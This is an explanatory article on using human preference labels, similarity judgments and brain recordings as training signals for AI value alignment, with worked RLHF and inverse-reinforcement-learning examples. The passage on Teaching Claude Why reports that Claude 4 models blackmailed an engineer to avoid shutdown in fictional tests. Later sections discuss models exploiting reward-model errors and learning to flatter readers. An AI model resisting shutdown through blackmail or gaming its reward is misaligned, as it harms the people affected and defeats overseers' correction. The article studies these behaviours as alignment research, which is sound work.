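# Human psychological and neural data as a training signal for value alignment

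## The human signals a model can be trained on

Value alignment is how well a system's choices match what people value. AI developers have mostly pursued it by showing a person two answers from a model, asking which is better, and training on the reply, which is called a preference label. Researchers have also trained models on other evidence of how people see and judge things. This includes which of three pictures people pick as the odd one out, the choices they make in psychology experiments, their hesitation over hard questions, which parts of a scene they look at, and recordings of their brains' electrical activity and blood flow.

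Some researchers want models that make fewer strange mistakes, such as a classifier that still recognises a dog in a pencil sketch. Others hope that a model with some of the structure of human thought will share more human values, or at least learn them from fewer examples. Making fewer strange mistakes would not show that a model does either.

### Preference labels and the reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each prompt, a language model produces two answers, an annotator marks the better one, and the developer stores the prompt with the preferred and rejected answers. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a single score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

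Scores and choices meet in a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics help with a cold. Answer A explains that they do not, and answer B recommends a course of them. The reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The sigmoid of the 1.5 gap is about 0.82, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A 82% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the annotator picks A and 1.70 if they pick B, and the correction to the gap is about four and a half times as strong in the second case. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore move the scores most, even when the annotator was wrong.

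*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to both responses' scores would therefore leave the predicted probability that one is preferred unchanged, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning without another score to compare it to.

In the last stage, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual form of this step, which includes a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was before this stage, which limits how far it can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

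Several of the known weaknesses are in the formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it cannot represent ties, that it reduces safety, accuracy and helpfulness to one number, and that reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. The formula also assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. Real preferences are sometimes circular, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes to different qualities dominating different comparisons. For example, a reader might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone, and C to A for brevity.

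Pooling many annotators adds another problem because the basic formula treats them as one person, although they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify the types of annotator in the pool; doing so requires rankings of three or more answers. The pooled score is therefore hardly a neutral "human preference". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares it to a hidden social welfare function, that is, a rule nobody openly chose for trading some people's wishes against others'.

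*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that annotators work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is false. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty with labels: developers rarely settle what annotators are for. Annotators might extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. The same question applies to other human signals, where the answer is probably narrower. A brain scan may be evidence of what someone values, but a person being scanned is not exercising authority on the public's behalf.

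### How laboratories teach values in 2026

Leading laboratories no longer rely only on human preference labels. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists constitutional AI and deliberative alignment as other prominent methods beside RLHF. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles. In deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason over written safety policies before it answers. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document that explains the behaviour the company wants and why. Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses, so training still involves comparisons, but an AI makes many of them. In model reports from autumn 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that later training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the constitution's values. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)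 describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which helps them follow the company's written policies. It also describes alignment work at stages from choosing pretraining data to grading answers.

One experiment shows why a laboratory might train a model on reasoning about values as well as on examples of good behaviour. Most of the alignment data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models came from ordinary chat-based RLHF, and the models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where they acted as agents with tools, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations. When another language model selected the transcripts, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selection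 by the preference model from RLHF worked less well, probably because that model was a poor judge of such situations. Transcripts in which the assistant reasoned openly about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. Conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma worked as well as that larger set, with only three million tokens, one twenty-eighth as many.

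This is one company's result on one model, with a preference model that the company has presumably since replaced. Still, it means that a new human signal has to improve on written explanations, which are cheap to produce, as well as on preference labels. Preference labels remain the natural baseline because, like the signals below, they come from people outside the developer's policy team.

### The other signals

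| Signal | What it captures | Fineness in time | Fineness in space | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgment | Which things a person finds alike | One answer every few seconds | None | Disagreement between people; effect of the other items on show |
| Behavioural data | Choices and actions in a task | One per trial, or continuous in games | None, or position on a screen | Inattention, guessing, differing strategies |
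| Response time | Delay between question and answer | Milliseconds | None | Fatigue, reading speed, distraction |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | Milliseconds | Roughly a word or a small object | Blinks, calibration drift, looking without attending |
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres | Muscle and eye movement; blurring by the skull |
| fMRI | Oxygen in the blood | Seconds | Millimetres | Head motion, breathing, heartbeat |
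| Implanted electrodes | Voltage on or inside the brain | Milliseconds | Millimetres, down to single neurons | Shifting electrodes; coverage of one small patch |

A similarity judgment can be a rating of how alike two things are, or a choice of the odd one out of three. Rating every pair soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 pictures make 499,500 pairs, so many studies collect a sample of triplets and use a model to estimate the rest. The answer to a question like "is the dog closer to the wolf than to the teddy bear?" carries at most one bit of information, as does a preference label, but it records how a person groups things and not which they consider better.

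Soft labels are a closely related signal that preserves people's uncertainty. If seven people in ten call a blurry animal a dog and three call it a wolf, the network trains on the 70–30 split instead of on "dog".

Behavioural data range from choices between gambles to moves in a computer game. A computer that records these choices can usually record response times too. Gaze is informative because human vision is sharp only at the centre, so people must look directly at the details they need. Mouse clicks can substitute for gaze data. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review, describes a study whose participants clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for recognising it. Researchers trained the internal activity of vision networks to match the clicked regions, and the networks came to rely less on fine, brittle texture and resisted deliberate attacks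 better.

Every method of recording brain activity involves tradeoffs. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, rates electroencephalography (EEG) as fast, portable and cheap but spatially coarse. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain in detail, including deep structures that process reward, but it tracks blood oxygen, which changes seconds after neurons fire. Electrodes on or inside the brain have good temporal and spatial resolution but require surgery, so these recordings come almost entirely from patients who already need the operation. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, is as fast as EEG and locates activity somewhat better, but the machine is expensive and can't be moved.

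Brain data has other problems besides noise. Donoso notes that activity patterns differ from person to person, so researchers have to map one person's signals onto another's before pooling them. Interpretation is also uncertain, because a single region takes part in many mental processes and its activity does not identify which one is under way. Averaging reduces the noise but takes time. Mineault and colleagues recommend recording each person for at least tens of hours, and ideally hundreds, to improve a large existing model.

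They also compare signals by information rate. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts the limit for a wide range of other overt behaviour at about 10. Among decoders of brain activity, implanted electrodes have reached 13.3 bits per second for attempted speech, fMRI has reached 7.0 for text, and EEG has reached 1.3 for free spelling. A much higher EEG figure, 16.9, comes from setups in which a person stares at one of several flickering targets and the brain's rhythm follows the flicker, which has little to do with thought. These rates measure how fast a cooperative person can communicate through a decoder, not how much a recording contains about what that person values, so they are not a ranking of signals for alignment.

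### Three routes into training

The lightest use of a human signal is as a regularizer, an extra term in the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch with the human data

A vision network might learn to name objects while the second term penalises it for producing different patterns for two images that look alike to a person or produce similar patterns in a person's brain. The number λ sets how strongly this penalty counts. At zero the human data have no effect, and at very high values the network matches the human data at the expense of its task.

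Alternatively, the signal can be the training target. For part of its training, the model learns only to predict the signal, such as the option a participant will choose or the fMRI response of a person listening to a story. Fine-tuning a pretrained model to predict neural recordings is called brain-tuning. Researchers hope that predicting the signal well requires internal features that are also useful for other tasks. If the dataset is small, the model can memorise the quirks of a few participants and lose some of what it learned earlier.

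Preference labels normally take the third route, reward, in which the signal scores what the model does and reinforcement learning trains the model to score higher. Implicit feedback, which people give without being asked to rate anything, can also serve as a reward. Donoso cites several studies in which a robot's learning algorithm used the EEG response of a person watching the robot make an error. As with other rewards, a system under strong pressure to raise a noisy score will learn to exploit the noise.

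Only human data used as a reward directly indicates that one output is better than another. A regularizer built from similarity judgments or brain scans can change how a network organises its inputs without specifying how it should act on them. Data used as a prediction target falls somewhere between the two, depending on whether the model is predicting a value judgment.

### What the studies measure

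A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a brain or network uses to encode an input. Researchers can read a network's representation directly as a list of numbers, the activations of some layer, but they have to infer a person's from brain recordings or similarity judgments.

Neural predictivity, often called a brain score, measures how well a model's internal activity predicts a person's brain activity. Researchers give the same pictures or sentences to the model and the person, then use part of the data to fit a simple (usually linear) map from the model's activity to the activity at each recording site. They then correlate the map's predictions with the recordings in the rest of the data.

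The result can be interpreted only relative to the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people or repeated measurements disagree. Suppose a person hears a story twice and the two recordings at one spot in the brain correlate at 0.25. Even a perfect model of that spot could then correlate with a single recording at no more than 0.5, the square root of 0.25. A score of 0.3, which looks low, is therefore 60% of the ceiling. Judgments also have a ceiling. If the most popular odd one out gets 70% of the votes on average, no model can match individual answers more than 70% of the time.

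Studies do not always distinguish between two kinds of robustness. Adversarial robustness is resistance to small input changes chosen to cause errors, such as pixel changes too faint for a person to notice that make a network label a cat as a truck. Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability to stay accurate on inputs unlike those seen in training, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, test models on "natural adversarial examples", which are unaltered photographs that fool most classifiers. Because the photographs are unaltered, a gain in accuracy on them counts as out-of-distribution robustness, despite the name.

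### Representational alignment without value alignment

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of things as similar. Sucholutsky and Griffiths define it as the share of triplet questions on which the two systems agree. A triplet question asks which of two objects is more similar to a third, so a dog, a wolf and a teddy bear give three questions. A person judges the dog more similar to the wolf, the wolf more similar to the dog, and the teddy bear more similar to the dog. A network that relies on fur texture judges the dog more similar to the teddy bear but agrees on the other two questions, so its alignment with the person is two thirds. With 100 objects, there are 485,100 such questions.

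There are decent reasons to expect this to help with values. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist watching an experiment with a modern chemist. Both know the materials, but they categorize them so differently that neither could easily explain to the other what matters about the result. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, formalize the point for systems that infer what people want from what they do. If a walker takes a longer route because it never occurred to her that a gate opens, an observer who assumes she knew will conclude that she prefers the longer route. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) adds that matching people's outputs in a limited test doesn't show that a model will match them elsewhere, and suggests that a human-like internal structure might be useful preparation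 for more targeted work on values.

Aligning a model's representations with people's is only preparation, though, because it doesn't determine which answers the model scores higher. Suppose the internal activity of the reward model from the antibiotics example matches people's answers to every triplet question, and its last layer turns that activity into a score. Multiplying that layer's weights by −1 leaves the representation and its alignment with people unchanged. But the two answers now score −2.0 and −0.5, and the predicted preference for the correct one drops from 82% to 18%. Every other preference also reverses. Similarly, a good con artist sees a situation much as the victim does but wants something else.

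This is compatible with *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), which found that agents with more human-like representations learned human value functions faster and took fewer unsafe actions while learning. The representations made human values easier to learn, but the agents still needed a training signal that conveyed those values.

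## Theory: what choices leave open and what brain data might add

Preference labels and most behavioural data record choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, usually assumes that people choose what is best for them apart from random slips. But people also make systematic errors, such as overconfidence or underestimating how long a job will take. A system that learns values from behaviour therefore has to work out both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it.

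Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. An explanation of the behaviour π only has to satisfy

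p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π.

### One choice, three explanations

Suppose a colleague regularly offers a smoker a cigarette and she always accepts.

| Explanation | Reward for accepting | Reward for declining | How she decides | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
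| She wants to smoke and is rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Buy her cigarettes |
| She wants not to smoke and is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Hide her cigarettes |
| She has no preference | 0 | 0 | Accepts regardless of reward | Leave her alone |

All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but the right way to help her depends on which one is true. The anti-rational explanation is the rational one with minus signs on both the rewards and the planner, which cancel out. You can change any explanation of anyone's behaviour in the same way without changing its predictions.

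Watching her for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If she smokes less when the price goes up, she could be rational and also value money, or she could be anti-rational and hate money, since an anti-rational person does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does for a person, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

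Choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, fails here too. If simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of a person, with all the biases that psychologists would recognise, is more complex than absurd ones like "she has no preference". It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture and is weaker than the rest, because human behaviour is intricate and a long explanation in terms of wants and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. The problem with the minus signs remains whether or not the conjecture is true.

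Nobody thinks the smoker is perfectly anti-rational, but intermediate explanations are harder to dismiss in practice. For example, she may be sensible about food and money but smoke against her own wishes. To choose among such explanations, an observer needs beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation cannot supply them. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

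RLHF's assumption about how people choose is built into the Bradley–Terry formula, which has annotators tending to choose the answer with the higher score. If they tended to choose the lower one instead, and the correct antibiotics answer scored −2.0 and the other −0.5, the predicted probability that an annotator picks the correct answer would still be 82%. The usual assumption is clearly the better one here, but it misleads when annotators make systematic mistakes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) points out that every RLHF algorithm assumes some model of how people form preferences, and that a poor model risks a poor reward function. The paper studies whether researchers can influence people to express preferences that fit the model better. Wynn's proof about learning values takes the value judgments as given, so it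 does not resolve the ambiguity in inferring values from choices.

### Would a brain recording break the tie?

If researchers scanned the smoker, they might find that a region known for tracking reward responds more strongly when she considers accepting. That would be evidence that she wants to smoke only if a higher reading means "better", which researchers have to decide because the recording is only a number. If a higher reading means "worse", the recording fits the anti-rational explanation just as well.

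Researchers learn what such a region does by recording it while people receive money or a drink, or decide how much to pay for something. They assume that people like these rewards and pay more for what they value more. So interpreting a scan still depends on a normative assumption, but researchers can make it in easy cases, because hardly anyone disputes that a thirsty person values water. The signal can then help with a disputed case, such as cigarettes, if it means the same thing there as it does for water. That is a further assumption, and it could be false.

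Armstrong and Mindermann give a more hopeful example in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

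Alice's decision procedure would tell them apart. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. A recording that showed which information her decision depended on would therefore be evidence about her goal. But the appendix presents her procedures as computer programs, whose variables have helpful names. Neurons have no such labels, so researchers would have to establish what a pattern of activity represents before they could infer the procedure from it.

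Brain data could rule out some explanations that behaviour leaves open, if researchers have independent grounds for interpreting the recordings. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with brain data for this reason, though they note that few researchers have explored this combination.

### From mammalian drives to the brain's reward function

A system that learns values by observing people has to start from a guess about those values. A better guess would let it learn from fewer examples and do less harm while it learns. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose basing this guess on biology. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they borrow a list of seven emotional systems from the neuroscientists Panksepp and Biven: seeking,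 rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. The circuits for these systems lie mainly in evolutionarily old regions beneath the cortex.

This amounts to a normative assumption with some biological support. A system that starts with the assumption that mammals value caring for their young can rule out the theory that a mother feeds her child because she wants it to starve. But the list doesn't settle how much weight care should get relative to rage, or whether to hide the smoker's cigarettes.

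Sarma and Hay hope that many apparent conflicts of values will turn out to be shallow. In their example, one friend wants to eat Indian food and the other Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second noodles, a Thai restaurant will satisfy both. It is less clear that this works for serious conflicts. Sarma and Hay count territoriality among the deeply rooted emotions that humans share with other animals, and when two groups want the same land, there may be no option that satisfies both.

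The underlying science is also unsettled. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) called for a project to replicate the main findings about the neuropsychology of human values before anyone uses them to design AI. They note that researchers disagree about whether emotions are innate programs or mostly products of social inference. If emotions are mostly products of social inference, a list of seven innate systems would be a poor starting guess.

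Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, divided human values differently, into reward systems common to all mammals, specifically human elaborations such as storytelling and gift-giving, and the products of people's deliberation about their values. They also planned to simulate simple animals, starting with a worm that has 302 neurons. Researchers could then study, for example, why some nervous systems are more prone to addiction, which resembles an AI system's exploitation of a flawed reward.

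Mineault and colleagues turn these ideas into more concrete research programmes. One, which they call brain-informed process supervision, is to fine-tune AI models on brain data. Ordinary process supervision trains a model on the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. Brain recordings might capture steps that people cannot describe, such as how a driver avoids an accident. They could also capture states that people's behaviour conceals, such as an intention to deceive. For instance, a language model might learn to generate predicted brain activity as a hidden intermediate step before it writes its reply.

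They argue that brain data is worth collecting if behaviour cannot supply the same information, or if brain data provides more information per dollar, which they consider a high bar. In 2024 they knew of no clear demonstration that fine-tuning on brain data helped with a problem specific to AI safety, and they cited a null result on moral decisions. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) has since adopted the term, but its example is a speech model that learned from less data and generalised better, which is not evidence about values.

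Their other programme is to infer the brain's own reward function, then give AI systems the desirable parts. This relies on one of the best-known results in computational neuroscience: many dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In the standard learning rule,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where δ is the error, r is the reward, V is the expected future reward in a situation, and γ discounts the future. Anyone who knows the other terms can solve for r. Suppose a diner expects a meal to be worth 2 and expects nothing further after it. If the error is −0.5, the meal was worth 1.5.

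Real brains are much more complicated. Dopamine signals differ between neurons, depend on states such as hunger, and change over time. Human reward has many components, and some saturate, as when water stops being rewarding to someone who has drunk enough. People also learn to value things they did not evolve to value, such as money or a style of music.

Songbirds suggest how this learning might work. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and its dopamine neurons later respond when its own singing comes out better or worse than expected. The cortex-like areas that learn the song compute the comparison, so the dopamine signal conveys how well the bird did but not what the song should sound like. If human cultural values work similarly, recordings from the reward system alone would miss much of their content.

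Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work Mineault and colleagues discuss, suggests a way to avoid some of this complexity. He argues that the learned parts of an adult brain are too complicated to decipher directly, but that all human motivation ultimately comes from relatively simple, genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He proposes that researchers work out the circuits behind social and moral intuitions, edit them, and build the result into AI. This would leave less to decode, but researchers would still need to know how those circuits produce adult values and which edits to make.

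The brain's representations also leave its objectives ambiguous. Mineault and colleagues cite a study of English speakers who listened to podcasts. A model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain activity equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so they were not translating German. Predicting brain activity well therefore does not establish that a model has the same objective as the brain.

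### Donoso's proposals for brain-trained models

Donoso, who works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, makes the most direct case for adding brain data to the training of large AI models. Donoso's paper is theoretical and tests neither of the methods it proposes.

In Donoso's argument, B(t) is a person's brain activity over time, A(t) is the person's observable actions, and B*(t) is the part of B(t) that researchers can record, with some error. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so Donoso treats A(t) as a projection of B(t). Different mental processes can lead to the same action, just as different objects can cast the same shadow. For example, two smokers may both accept a cigarette, one happily and the other after a struggle. Donoso hypothesizes that B*(t) contains some of what is missing from A(t), including motives, hesitations and rejected alternatives.

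Brain activity almost certainly contains more information than behaviour. The usefulness of brain data depends on how much of that extra information remains in the recording, B*(t), and whether it concerns values. A recording also loses information that actions preserve. For example, an annotator's written explanation of a choice may convey the reason for it much more precisely than a blurry scan does. Donoso therefore proposes adding brain data to ordinary training data rather than replacing that data.

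The first method, reinforcement learning from human brain, extends RLHF. An annotator reads a model's answer while a device records activity from regions involved in valuation, and the model then trains to maximise the average of

r(x, y) + α B_value(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r is the usual reward model's score. The last term is the KL penalty from ordinary RLHF, where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before this stage. B_value, the new term, is a single number derived from brain activity, and α sets its weight.

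Suppose a frank answer scores 2.0 with the reward model and 0.2 on the brain signal, while a flattering answer scores 1.5 and 0.9. Ignoring the penalty, the frank answer wins by 2.10 to 1.95 when α is 0.5, but the flattering answer wins by 2.4 to 2.2 when α is 1. So α determines which signal prevails when an annotator's stated judgment and brain activity conflict, and nothing in the recording can establish the right value for it.

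Training also produces far more answers than people could read in a scanner, so a second model would have to predict the brain signal for most of them. The language model could then learn to exploit that predictor's mistakes, as it can with an ordinary reward model. Researchers have tried EEG signals as rewards in robotics and image generation, but not at the scale of training a general-purpose assistant.

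Donoso also suggests more limited uses of brain data. Brain signals of confidence could determine how much each rating counts, or the reward model could learn to predict brain signals alongside ratings, which might make it more robust. These seem more promising as a first step because the annotator's explicit judgment would still determine which answer is better, and a misread brain signal would do less damage.

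The second method, chain of thought from human brain, applies to reasoning. A person considers a possible next step in solving a problem while a device records activity in brain regions involved in control and decision-making. The formula resembles the one above, but it scores a step instead of a whole answer and subtracts a brain signal that indicates the step is unreliable. If every available step gets a large penalty, the model could go back and try another path.

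However, people can spend days on a hard problem, and recordings cover much shorter periods. Donoso suggests breaking long problems into short ones, but nobody knows whether the results would carry over. The method also works only if the person can follow the reasoning. Even if it worked perfectly, it would teach a model when to doubt a step, which is useful for both good and bad ends.

### Whether brain signals measure values

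People can want something without liking it. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and barely enjoy it. The seeking system on Sarma and Hay's list, which they associate with dopamine, drives exploration and can bring good or bad feelings. Donoso describes the ventral striatum, a deep brain region central to reward, as motivating effort even when people are not consciously aware of the incentive. A model trained to increase this kind of brain activity might learn to write answers that people feel compelled to keep reading, whether or not they are glad they did.

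In the formula for δ, a reward that someone fully expects produces no prediction error when it arrives. Using raw prediction errors as a training reward would therefore favour pleasant surprises over reliable help.

The best reply is to record more than one signal at more than one time. Donoso proposes monitoring several regions together, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which tracks the size of rewards people receive, while controlling for novelty, effort and self-control. Researchers could compare anticipation before an answer with the response after it. Behaviour has the same problem, since people click on things they later regret, but a considered preference label may be less vulnerable to this problem than a click or a dopamine signal.

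Reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, is unreliable even when the recording is clean. Donoso's own account links the ventral striatum to predicting rewards, motivating effort, seeking novelty and confirming a new rule during reasoning. If it becomes active while someone reads an answer, the answer may be good, or novel, or just what the reader already suspected. If the activity reflects the last of these, training on it would encourage a model to agree with people.

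A brain region's response is weaker evidence that a reader values an answer if the region also responds for other reasons. Suppose a region responds to 80% of the answers a reader values and 40% of the rest, and the reader values one answer in five. By Bayes' rule, when the region responds, there is a 33% chance that the reader values the answer. With a more selective signal that occurs for only 10% of the rest, the chance rises to 67%.

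Reverse inference is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers can improve it by using patterns across many regions and testing their predictions on new people. Donoso cites work that defends it in roughly this way. An annotation session also narrows the possibilities, because the researchers know what the person is reading and what the task is. Still, they need to test the decoder against an independent measure of value, which will usually be a rating or a choice, so the brain signal will contain some of the errors it was supposed to correct.

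People also don't always endorse what they feel. Someone may feel hostile towards a stranger and reject the feeling a moment later, or want cake but stand by a decision not to eat it. Donoso regards the automatic nature of some brain signals as an advantage because it gives them a degree of objectivity. It does make them harder to fake, but a person's first reaction is not necessarily closer to their values than their judgment on reflection, and for many moral questions it is probably further away.

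The strongest case for brain data here is that it could provide a check on stated judgments. People also misreport their values, for instance to please a researcher, and when they act, they tend to discount the future more than they approve of. Because ratings, actions and brain signals have different biases, disagreement between them could flag cases to re-examine. The brain's value signals also change when people exercise self-control, so a recording might help identify a conflict between impulse and resolution. Someone would still have to decide which side to favour, and the annotator is the obvious person to ask.

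A faithful copy of human motivation would include its faults. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. They recommend copying selectively, keeping capacities such as cooperation while leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power. Preference labels also carry human faults, so this is not a reason to reject brain data in particular.

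The easiest features to select are those that are useful whatever one's values. Mineault and colleagues consider the thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips. If its reward for paperclips saturated, as a thirsty person's reward for water does, it would have less reason to continue. Engineers could borrow saturation without copying anyone's desires. Selecting among social motives is harder, because loyalty to one's own group and hostility to others may share some mechanisms. It also requires a standard for which motives are good, which brain data cannot supply because the brain produces the bad motives too.

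## Experiments that fit vision models to human similarity judgments

People report similarity judgments directly, so the judgments need no decoding, and researchers already have millions of them. This makes them a good way to test whether human data improves a model at all. The experiments use photographs, mostly of objects and animals, to test whether a vision model trained on the judgments groups pictures as people do, and whether it gets better at learning new categories or recognising unfamiliar pictures.

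### How a model picks the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and vision models both reliably pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. The models rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture, according to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025).

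Picking the odd one out amounts to picking the most similar pair. In a vision model, a common measure of the similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their representations: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. A softmax then turns the three similarities into probabilities:

P(i and j are the closest pair) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

If the similarity is 2 for the fox and the cat, 1 for the fox and the starfish, and 0 for the cat and the starfish, the model gives the starfish a 67% chance of being the odd one out, the cat 24% and the fox 9%.

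With two options instead of three, a softmax is the same as the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry formula. The training loss works as it does for a reward model. In this three-option example, the loss is 0.41 if the person picks the starfish and 2.41 if they pick the fox.

The main training set is THINGS, which has 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 pictures, each of a different kind of object. The answers cover less than half a percent of the about one billion possible triplets. The researchers drew the triplets at random, so most contain three unrelated things, such as a lemon, a telephone booth and a gazelle. The answers therefore contain a lot of information about broad categories like food and animals, but very little about how a poodle differs from a retriever.

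### From reweighted features to gLocal

An early study by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, used ratings instead of triplets. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs of photographs from 0 to 10. The photographs came in six sets of 120, such as animals, fruits and furniture, and every pair within a set received ten ratings. Image classifiers of the time predicted the ratings fairly well, but their representations lacked the clear clusters found in the human ratings.

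The researchers left the networks alone and learned one weight for each feature:

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

Here f_ik is the value of feature k for picture i, and w_k is the feature's weight. If a network had only two features, "animal" and "green", a frog would have both, a dog would have only "animal", and a lettuce would have only "green". Without weights, the frog would be equally similar to the dog and the lettuce. With a weight of 2 on "animal" and 0.5 on "green", its similarity would be 2 to the dog and 0.5 to the lettuce.

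Reweighting nearly doubled the share of the variation in ratings that the networks explained, measured on pairs left out of the fitting. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the gain, even with thousands of weights to choose, because the share never reached 1% when Peterson and colleagues shuffled the features before fitting. But the weights were specific to one kind of object, and those learned on fruits predicted ratings of animals poorly.

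Predicting the ratings better also doesn't make a network more useful. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tried to make networks more useful by fitting a linear transformation, a matrix W plus a constant shift, that changed a network's features to match the THINGS answers. A simple version improved the match with people but made the network worse at other tasks. Random triplets almost never compare two breeds of dog, so the transformation could scramble the breeds without increasing the loss. Of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, only 12.2% still had the same nearest neighbour after the simple transformation.

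Their solution, gLocal, minimises a sum of three terms:

(1 − α) × mismatch with human answers + α × change in each picture's neighbours + λ × distance of W from a scaled identity matrix

A scaled identity matrix stretches all features equally, so it leaves relative similarities unchanged. With gLocal, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour, and the match with human judgments was only marginally worse than with the simple version. The transformed networks were better than the originals at learning categories from a few examples and at detecting anomalies. Most of the protection came from limiting the size of the change. A version without the neighbour term still preserved 73.7% of nearest neighbours, but it did worse on other tasks.

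The benefits also depend on what kind of similarity people judged. DreamSim (Fu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes vision models on human judgments of whole images, which capture a more immediate visual likeness than the THINGS judgments do. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Sundaram and colleagues in which DreamSim models outperformed the original models at counting objects, retrieving pictures of a particular object and dividing an image into its parts.

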